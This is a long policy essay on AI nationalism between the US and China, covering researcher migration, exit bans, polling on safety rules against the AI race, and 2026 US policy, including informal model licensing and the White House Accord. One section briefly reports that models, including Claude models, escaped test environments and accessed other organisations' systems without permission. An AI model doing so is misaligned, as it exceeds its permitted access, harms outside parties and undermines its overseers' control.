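Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts the inflow of AI specialists to the United States at 89 percent below its 2017 level, after a fall of 80 percent in the latest year. If both figures come from the same series, the inflow had already fallen by a little under half before that year. The timing of the drop fits the new visa policies, but the count covers all nationalities, and better jobs elsewhere could also explain part of the drop. Fortune (2026) reports that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

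Nearly 70 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were still in the country in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to data from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the affiliations of 271 of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found that 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. This differs from the finding that 87 in 100 stayed in the United States because that sample began with people who worked in America, while Hoover's began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company.

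Some established scientists have also moved to China. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong) counts at least 85 scientists who left American posts for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions from the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. Only a handful worked on AI. None of these figures reflect any impact of the Chinese rules of September 2026, because they were collected before the rules took effect.

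### Do the controls protect technology?

Some AI secrets have leaked. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. Poaching is a separate problem, because an engineer who changes jobs may take years of experience to a rival without breaking any law. An exit ban does prevent engineers from leaving the country to join a foreign lab, such as one in California.

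Nationality is a poor way to identify another case like Ding's, however. Suppose the United States had excluded all 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample because some might go home. It would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to keep out the ten who left. Nothing suggests that those ten took secrets with them, and they would probably have done their research in China anyway. A defender of the rule could reply that losing one founder like Yang Zhilin matters more than keeping many ordinary researchers, but that assumes he could not have built Moonshot without his American doctorate. The work of DeepSeek researchers who never left China makes that assumption less safe than it once was.

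Screening particular projects or institutions, as the 2020 proclamation tries to do, is easier to defend. It still causes some discrimination, because officials have to decide which Chinese universities are suspect, and an applicant can't change where she studied.

Officials choose people for China's lists by their importance, so the safest time to leave is before becoming important. Bloomberg similarly concludes that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and going. Returnees such as Yang founded some of China's best labs, and the lists may also deter other researchers abroad from coming back. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks restricting skilled workers will hurt China more than restricting capital. According to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026), she warns of engineers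 who refuse jobs abroad for fear of an indefinite ban. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

The harm from a travel ban may take years to appear, while the ban stops departures at once. Officials who would be blamed for the next leak therefore have a reason to choose a ban even if it weakens Chinese AI later. Most Chinese-trained researchers were already staying in China before the bans, so the government is risking resentment to keep many people who had no plans to leave.

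### Public demand and official initiative

The Chinese public showed more alarm than enthusiasm about the September rules. One Beijing resident said he had felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Another said colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before the deadline. The *Global Times* accused foreign media of inventing the alarm, but the internet regulator then assured ordinary travellers that the rules did not target them, as ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports. This reassurance suggests that the public had not asked for the rules.

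The worry was mostly about ordinary travel, so it doesn't show what people think of bans on AI engineers. Some of those who accused Manus of running away might well support them. But officials imposed the approval lists in private, and the foreign ministry said it knew nothing of the Manus ban. A government trying to please nationalists would more likely have publicized both. The restrictions came almost entirely from officials, and the best evidence of their motive is the concern about leaks and departures that the rules and the reports describe.

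Americans support limits on some foreigners more than on others. Pew Research Center found in early 2021 that 55 percent of adults favoured limiting the number of Chinese students, although 80 percent thought it good for universities to accept international students, so at least 35 percent held both views. In an earlier Pew survey, 78 percent wanted to encourage highly skilled people to immigrate. These polls predate the current AI race, and none asked about AI researchers, but they match the evidence on takeovers, where Americans also judged foreigners by country.

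Public sentiment therefore gives politicians room to restrict Chinese students but much less reason to restrict skilled immigrants in general. The H-1B fee nevertheless restricts skilled immigrants. It meets a demand from the smaller part of Trump's movement that had campaigned against the visa, and it reflects both nationalist sentiment and complaints about employers and wages. The wider public was closer to the nationalists on Chinese students, yet Trump defended the 600,000 visas for them despite loud objections from allies such as the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. He did so because he wanted a trade deal with Beijing and American universities wanted the tuition fees.

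## Will voters give up safety rules to stay ahead of a rival country?

Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that the rules would let China win. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between safety rules and speed, more usually pick safety rules. The margin is smaller when the question emphasizes a Chinese threat, and few voters care enough about AI for either preference to decide their vote.

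### How much Americans care about leading

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent to 34), and people aged 65 or older were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. Older Americans and Republicans were also the most likely to see foreign investment as a security threat in Kleinberg's poll, so the wish to lead in AI may be part of a wider concern about national strength.

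In the Pew survey, only 12 percent of Americans said the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent said China was, 18 percent called the two equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports stronger support for American leadership in AI. RAND, a research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a competition the country must win. But a 6 is lukewarm, and 56 percent gave an 8 or higher. The gap between that figure and Pew's 43 percent may reflect the different scales rather than a change in opinion. Neither survey mentioned the trade-offs of leading, which made it easy for respondents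 to rate leadership as important.

RAND found that people who said they knew AI applications well rated American leadership in AI as more important, even after accounting for sex, education and age. But they were no more worried than other people about China becoming the leader. RAND infers that the wish to lead is partly about seizing the technology's opportunities, while the worry about China comes from a broader rivalry. The wish to lead looks like techno-nationalism, and the worry resembles the distrust of Chinese buyers in the takeover experiments. Neither feeling stops people from using Chinese products. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores after its release in January 2025.

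### Choosing between rules and the lead

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* that a majority preferred stricter safety rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Yet most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both, but that most put safety first when they have to choose.

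Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll that found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the idea that America must lead China in technology. Someone can support all of these ideas, so the poll doesn't show whether voters would give up safety rules to stay ahead. Its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

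Three other polls did force a choice and published figures. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and a rapid one. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, lightly regulated companies or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". In October 2026 Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster, asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio, about 500 in each state, whether the country should pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it was not always first in the AI race. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Inquire did not disclose who paid for the poll.

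| Poll | The alternative to caution or rules | Chose caution or rules | Chose the alternative | Caution or rules, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | Innovation first, with fewer rules | 67% | 24% | 74% |
| Inquire, Ohio, October 2026 | Innovation first, with fewer rules | 67% | 26% | 72% |
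| Napolitan, March 2026 | Avoiding strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 57% |

*Sources: Balara; Stanciuc; Napolitan News Service.*

Most people with an opinion chose caution in every poll, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. Fox News offered a "careful" approach, which few people would reject. Inquire called the safety measures reasonable and described losing the lead mildly, since a country that is "not always first" may still be first most of the time. Napolitan described the loss as China becoming the world leader and got the narrowest majority. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the wording can't explain the whole range. Still, support for caution was among the highest on the one question that mentioned no rival. In that question, from a September 2025 Gallup poll cited in the consumer group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026),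 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

In a September 2026 Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether the country should accept falling behind to reduce that risk, with no majority in favor. Their hesitation is strange unless many of them think that slowing down in one country would not remove the danger.

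Republicans generally favor safety rules too, but by smaller margins than voters overall. In Inquire's poll, they chose safety measures over fewer regulations by 50 percent to 39 in Iowa and 56 to 38 in Ohio, well below the figures for all voters. Change Research also found Republicans more opposed to regulation than others, though more of them wanted it than didn't. Napolitan News Service (2026) found the opposite party difference, with 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats seeing light regulation as the bigger risk, although a 6-point gap between groups that small may be chance.

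A national survey in September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, helps explain the pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but that the parties differ on competing with other countries. Republicans, then, care about as much about safety as Democrats do but more about competition, so a question that makes people choose between the two divides the parties more.

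### What the choice leaves out

People who choose safety rules in these polls may mean different things, because the questions are vague about how much the rules would slow AI development and what falling behind would involve. A strict rule might delay one model by two months, or stop companies from training larger models for years. Falling behind might mean that a Chinese chatbot writes better advertising copy, or that Chinese hackers can shut down American power stations. The pollster doesn't learn which of these respondents had in mind.

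The questions also leave out how likely the loss is. Suppose two voters both think there is a 40 percent chance that China will lead in AI if the United States does nothing. One believes strict rules would raise it to 45 percent, and the other believes they would raise it to 80. They dread Chinese leadership equally, but the first may choose rules and the second speed. Their answers would then look like a disagreement about values, although they disagree only about a forecast. A similar problem arises with the 36 percent of Americans in the Pew survey who think China is already ahead, because the questions ask them to give up a lead they believe their country has lost.

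Voters who like safety rules may still distrust everyone who would write them. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Voters in the Fox News poll divided almost evenly on whether the tech industry itself, state governments or Congress should oversee the technology. A candidate who promised a federal AI regulator might therefore win over far fewer voters than the 80 percent who favoured a careful approach.

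*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey in which 1,202 adults judged arguments for and against a proposal before giving their final view. The proposal would require new AI programs that make important decisions, such as those about loans or medical coverage, to pass tests before release. Sixty percent found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation and lose some of the benefits of AI, but 79 percent still favoured the tests, including 84 percent of Republicans.

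So support for safety rules doesn't simply come from people who haven't thought about the costs. But none of the arguments about testing mentioned China, and testing loan software is very different from limiting a frontier lab. A conjoint experiment could address the question more directly by varying the length of the delay and the odds of losing the lead, as the takeover experiments varied the buyer's country. It would show how much of a lead people would give up for a given amount of safety.

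### Can talk of a race change minds?

Zhang and Dafoe tested arms-race messages in a survey experiment published in 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. Three other groups each read a short news article:

- In the first, a security official argued that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
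- The second warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

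On average, people agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most did not see investment and cooperation as opposites. The nationalist article changed neither answer. The only clear effect came from the article that quoted Musk, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

The evidence for that effect is weak. The Hawking article gave the same warning and had no effect, so the result may have depended on who delivered the message, or it may have been chance, since it was one of six comparisons. The nationalist article's failure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the control group had already read about an arms race, which left the article little to add. The experiment was also run before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot or had reason to think about who led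 in AI.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, later found a larger effect. At first, 66 percent of the Americans it polled preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. When the group asked again after questions about the threat of the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

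The same people answered twice and no comparison group skipped the questions about China, so this was not a proper experiment. Some respondents may have guessed what the pollster hoped to hear. Others may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect. But the direction of the effect fits the wording differences between the other polls, and the majority did not flip even in this openly partisan survey.

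A few survey questions are also a poor substitute for years of political speeches. American politicians have talked about an AI race with China since well before 2025. That talk may have slowed the public's shift towards caution, but it didn't prevent it. In Napolitan's polls, the share of voters who think AI programs like ChatGPT are good for America fell from 48 percent in July 2025 to 39 percent in March 2026, while the share who think they are bad rose from 28 to 39 percent.

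### Opinion in other countries

The best cross-country comparison is a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between paired proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

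Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. This understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim and people had to choose based on something else. If the features were mixed at random, people picked safety roughly 60 percent of the time when the two proposals had different aims. That is close to the Napolitan figure for voters who had made up their minds.

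Americans, Britons and Germans were among the respondents who most strongly preferred safety, so living in a leading AI country does not by itself make people willing to give it up. The preference was weaker in Brazil and South Africa and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if they had no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. Fox News found a similar split in May 2026, when 51 percent of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted to act alone.

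The experiment referred to innovation but never to a rival, so it leaves open whether Chinese citizens would give up safety to beat the United States. The Chinese figures also need caution because Beijing already regulates AI closely. Support for regulating AI was higher in China than in most of the other countries, but respondents who support it are siding with the government, and those who disagree may keep quiet. The sample matched the population by age, gender and education, but it came from a commercial survey company's panel, whose members are probably more urban and more at ease with technology than the average citizen. A study of how framing AI as a race between countries affects Chinese opinion would also need questions about national rivalry, the kind that Chilton and colleagues could not get approved.

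### Do voters demand victory?

Americans generally want their country to lead in AI, but most of those who choose between winning and safety rules put the rules first. Less than half call leadership very important. Voters do care about China, though, as the Politico and New Majority polls show.

Voters seem more eager to keep AI from rivals than to race them. Inquire tested ten proposals in Iowa and Ohio, and keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands was the most popular in both, with 94 percent support in Iowa and 93 percent in Ohio. Government testing before release got 85 and 87 percent. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a similar wish to keep AI from enemies among voters in competitive states and districts, although the institute campaigns for such rules. Nationalist sentiment can lead voters to support restrictions on AI companies as easily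 as to oppose them.

Economic populism also increases demand for rules. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties think the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Voters who back regulation for that reason won't be moved much by a warning that it would hold back those billionaires, even if China benefits.

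None of these polls is strong evidence of how people vote. In the survey Gold describes, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. More than seven in ten voters in Inquire's poll said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures, but that is easy to say after several minutes of questions about AI.

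Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward. Democrats led Republicans by 23 percent to 21 on handling AI in the AP-NORC survey, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month.

A Democratic primary for Congress in New York came closest to testing the issue. Alex Bores, who supports AI regulation and was a leading target of the industry, lost. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, a network of political groups whose backers include Anthropic had spent roughly $12 million to support him. The network's chair, Brad Carson, warned before the vote against reading too much into the result, because other issues mattered too. He had an interest in playing down a defeat, but he was right that a single primary can't separate views on AI from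 views on the candidate.

How much voters care about AI can change quickly, though. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in one survey but had risen faster than any other. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion, where polls did little to predict how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022. An accident with an American model or a Chinese breakthrough could make voters care about AI just as suddenly, but the accident would probably increase support for safety rules, while the breakthrough would probably reduce it.

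## Does nationalist pressure lead to safety restrictions on frontier labs?

Nationalist pressure leads governments to restrict AI companies, but mostly in ways that keep foreigners out. Rules on what a lab must test or may train would also slow a country's own companies, so nationalist pressure usually works against such rules. In the United States, officials and companies agreed on safety checks in 2026 mainly because AI models had started breaking into other people's computers. No American law yet limits what a lab may train.

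### What a restriction can limit

A government can decide who owns a lab, who may use its models, what it must test and what it may train. China intervened in ownership when it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, although Manus builds on other companies' models. The US Commerce Department restricted access in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. A testing rule might require a lab to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon and let outsiders verify the result. A training rule might make the lab wait before it uses a new model to build a stronger one.

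Export bans and blocked sales serve people who want to keep AI out of Chinese hands. Limits on training don't serve that goal unless Chinese labs obey them too, and testing rules help only if the tests look for dangers that a foreign enemy could exploit. The American and Chinese cases mostly fit this pattern.

| What the rule limits | Main case | Force | Effect of nationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | China's order on Manus | Binding | Favours the rule |
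| Use of models | US letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 | Binding letter, informal request | Favours keeping foreigners out, less clearly limits at home |
| Testing | White House Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Mixed |
| Training | Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 | None yet | Mostly against |

### The race with China as an argument against rules

American technology companies were using China to argue against regulation years before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, when he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. By 2023, according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), industry and national security figures were using the same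 argument against antitrust and data privacy rules for the largest companies.

In 2024 opponents of a California AI safety bill appealed to nationalist sentiment. The bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. A website that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, though perhaps not because of this argument. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

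President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government, on his first day back in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's rules had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so his administration could only have used R1 to justify the decision afterwards.

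The argument then spread through lobbying and election spending. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. In May 2026 Sacks wrote that winning the race meant clearing "bureaucratic hurdles", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

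Transformer says its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which supports some regulation and competes with several of these companies. The funding matters little for the statements the article quotes, because they are public. It matters more for the article's suggestion that the race argument has distorted policy, since the examples show how often companies used the argument but not how many votes it changed. Most voters who have to choose put safety rules ahead of the lead in the AI race, so this pressure came largely from companies and politicians.

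The argument can be sound even when its proponents profit from it. Suppose an American lab would build a model capable of designing a dangerous virus in January, and a Chinese lab would match it in July. If a safety law delays the American lab by three months, it still gets there first, in April. If the law delays it by nine months, the Chinese lab gets there first. The world then has six more months before such a model exists, but the American government has no say over its safeguards. Someone who thinks Chinese safeguards would be worse, or who fears what Beijing would do with the lead, can reasonably reject that trade.

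As the example shows, the argument is a good reason to reject a nine-month delay, but not to reject tests that take three weeks. It also assumes that the Chinese lab would progress at the same speed if the American one slowed down, although Chinese labs may learn partly by copying the answers of American models.

The Chinese government may not be racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most tasks). Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI applications through industry. Yet the chief executives of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and a company can reach a dangerous capability without a national plan. The lack of a plan makes the race less urgent for American officials, but they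 still face the problem of a Chinese lab that ignores American rules.

### From "national asset" to government control

The belief that AI decides a country's future can also lead officials to control AI. Officials who regard a model as something like a weapons design will want to know what it can do before a rival does, and then to have a say in who gets it. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved from the first aim to the second within four weeks.

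On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit their most advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. The order described the framework as voluntary, and Just Security explains that the administration could not lawfully have made it compulsory without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

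Critics on the left and right called this a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order in effect required approval before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached the same view about OpenAI in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

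Informal licensing works because a lab knows what may happen if it refuses. No law lets an official deny GPT-5.6 a licence for sale inside the United States. But the Anthropic letter had just shown that the Commerce Department could make a lab lose its customers within a day, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Under an ordinary licensing law, companies would at least know what they have to prove and how to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August but reportedly declined to publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company without clear rules.

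The evidence for nationalism as the motive is mixed. According to the foundation, GPT-5.6 went only to a small set of American companies, which is consistent with treating the model as a national asset. But most Americans couldn't use it either, which doesn't fit a simple wish to put Americans first. Fear of cyberattacks explains both facts better, since officials worried about what anyone could do with the models and trusted a few American firms to use them first.

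Transformer's hostile account, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suggests that the administration was mostly punishing Anthropic for their earlier quarrel over military use. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later make that less likely to be the full explanation, though the quarrel may explain why Anthropic got a legal order and OpenAI got a request.

Critics of these controls also appeal to the rivalry with China. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could let Chinese companies win foreign customers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that vetting models before release would copy Beijing, which decides what AI products its citizens may use. It also fears that an administration able to block a lab's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety. That danger is greater if the rules are secret, because outsiders cannot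 tell a safety condition from a political one.

Limiting who can use a model addresses only some of its safety risks. It makes it harder for criminals to misuse GPT-5.6, but does nothing about a model that the lab uses internally to design its successor, or one that escapes from a test before release. Such an escape happened in the summer of 2026.

### The White House Accord

That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours.

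Washington resisted. Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found neither Trump nor Congress in a hurry to act. On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

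- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

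The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House set two deadlines. The six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies will therefore have hired their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will use. None of the four layers stops a company from training or releasing a model that fails.

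The accidents explain the accord better than nationalism does, since the accord's wording about models that hack closely matches what the companies had just admitted. Techno-nationalism helps explain why its restrictions are so light. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and promised that day not to "stifle" the technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

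The public, including the president's own voters, would probably have accepted more regulation than he asked of the companies. In a survey of 1,330 adults that February and March, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Among Republicans, 53 percent said too little.

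### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". On 30 November he published an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five elements:

1. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the labs.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with access much like an employee's.
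4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves in a fast loop without a human check. He suggests that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to develop the next one.
5. The government would help pace the whole frontier. Amodei suggests it should have the power to block training or releases.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

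Amodei also accepts part of the race argument. He rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the worry about China as being that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Under this plan, the restrictions on foreigners that nationalists favour would allow time for the domestic restrictions they usually oppose.

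Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on how often labs would have to wait. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up at most about half of it, but waits for three generations of models would total six to nine months. That total is an upper limit on the delay, because researchers could still work on the next model themselves or use older models to help. Because the waits add up, someone worried about China might accept one waiting period but fear a permanent rule. This also explains why Amodei pairs the rule with export controls that could lengthen the lead.

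Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this would hardly slow a dangerous race. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. It wants every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, and adopting only 14 days alone makes sense if it expects rivals to overtake it while it waits. Amodei argues for a law because only a law can bind every lab. A law can solve the race between American companies, but it can't bind Chinese ones, so nationalist objections apply much more to training limits than to audits.

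Sacks answered that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture", rules that large companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't. Audits and evaluators cost about the same whether a company earns $50 million or $50 billion, so they are a much heavier burden for the smaller one. In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft bill by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. He warned that as computing gets cheaper, that threshold would cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

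His point about the line is a good one, but it supports raising the line over time or tying it to a company's spending, and he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have the opposite worry, that small models anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards left. In these replies Sacks talked about start-ups rather than China. Opponents of safety rules evidently don't need the race argument, and suspicion of large companies can lead people to oppose regulation as well as support it.

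On the day Amodei's essay came out, Brockman and Altman signed a memo asking for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Fifteen months earlier, Brockman had helped launch Leading the Future. Either he changed his mind as the models improved, or he opposed scattered state rules but supports national ones. By early December, the companies' appeals had produced no new law.

### Should the public own the labs?

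One popular proposal for restricting AI companies, from Senator Bernie Sanders, has little to do with foreigners. On 2 June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest American AI firms, payable in shares. An independent commission would run the resulting fund, which Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion, Newsday reports. The public would get dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

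In Verasight's June survey of 1,690 adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 64 percent in a version of the question that named Sanders, Gizmodo reports. Two polls from August 2025, when the government took a 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel, asked about ownership on different grounds.

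| Poll | What people judged | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan, August 2025 | A significant federal stake in a private company | 23% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | The Intel stake | 43% |
| Plymouth Union Public, August 2025 | Stakes in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money | 62% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Half of AI firms' stock in a public fund, with Sanders named | 64% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, without his name | 69% |

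*Sources: Napolitan News Service; The Washington Times; Gizmodo; TNW.*

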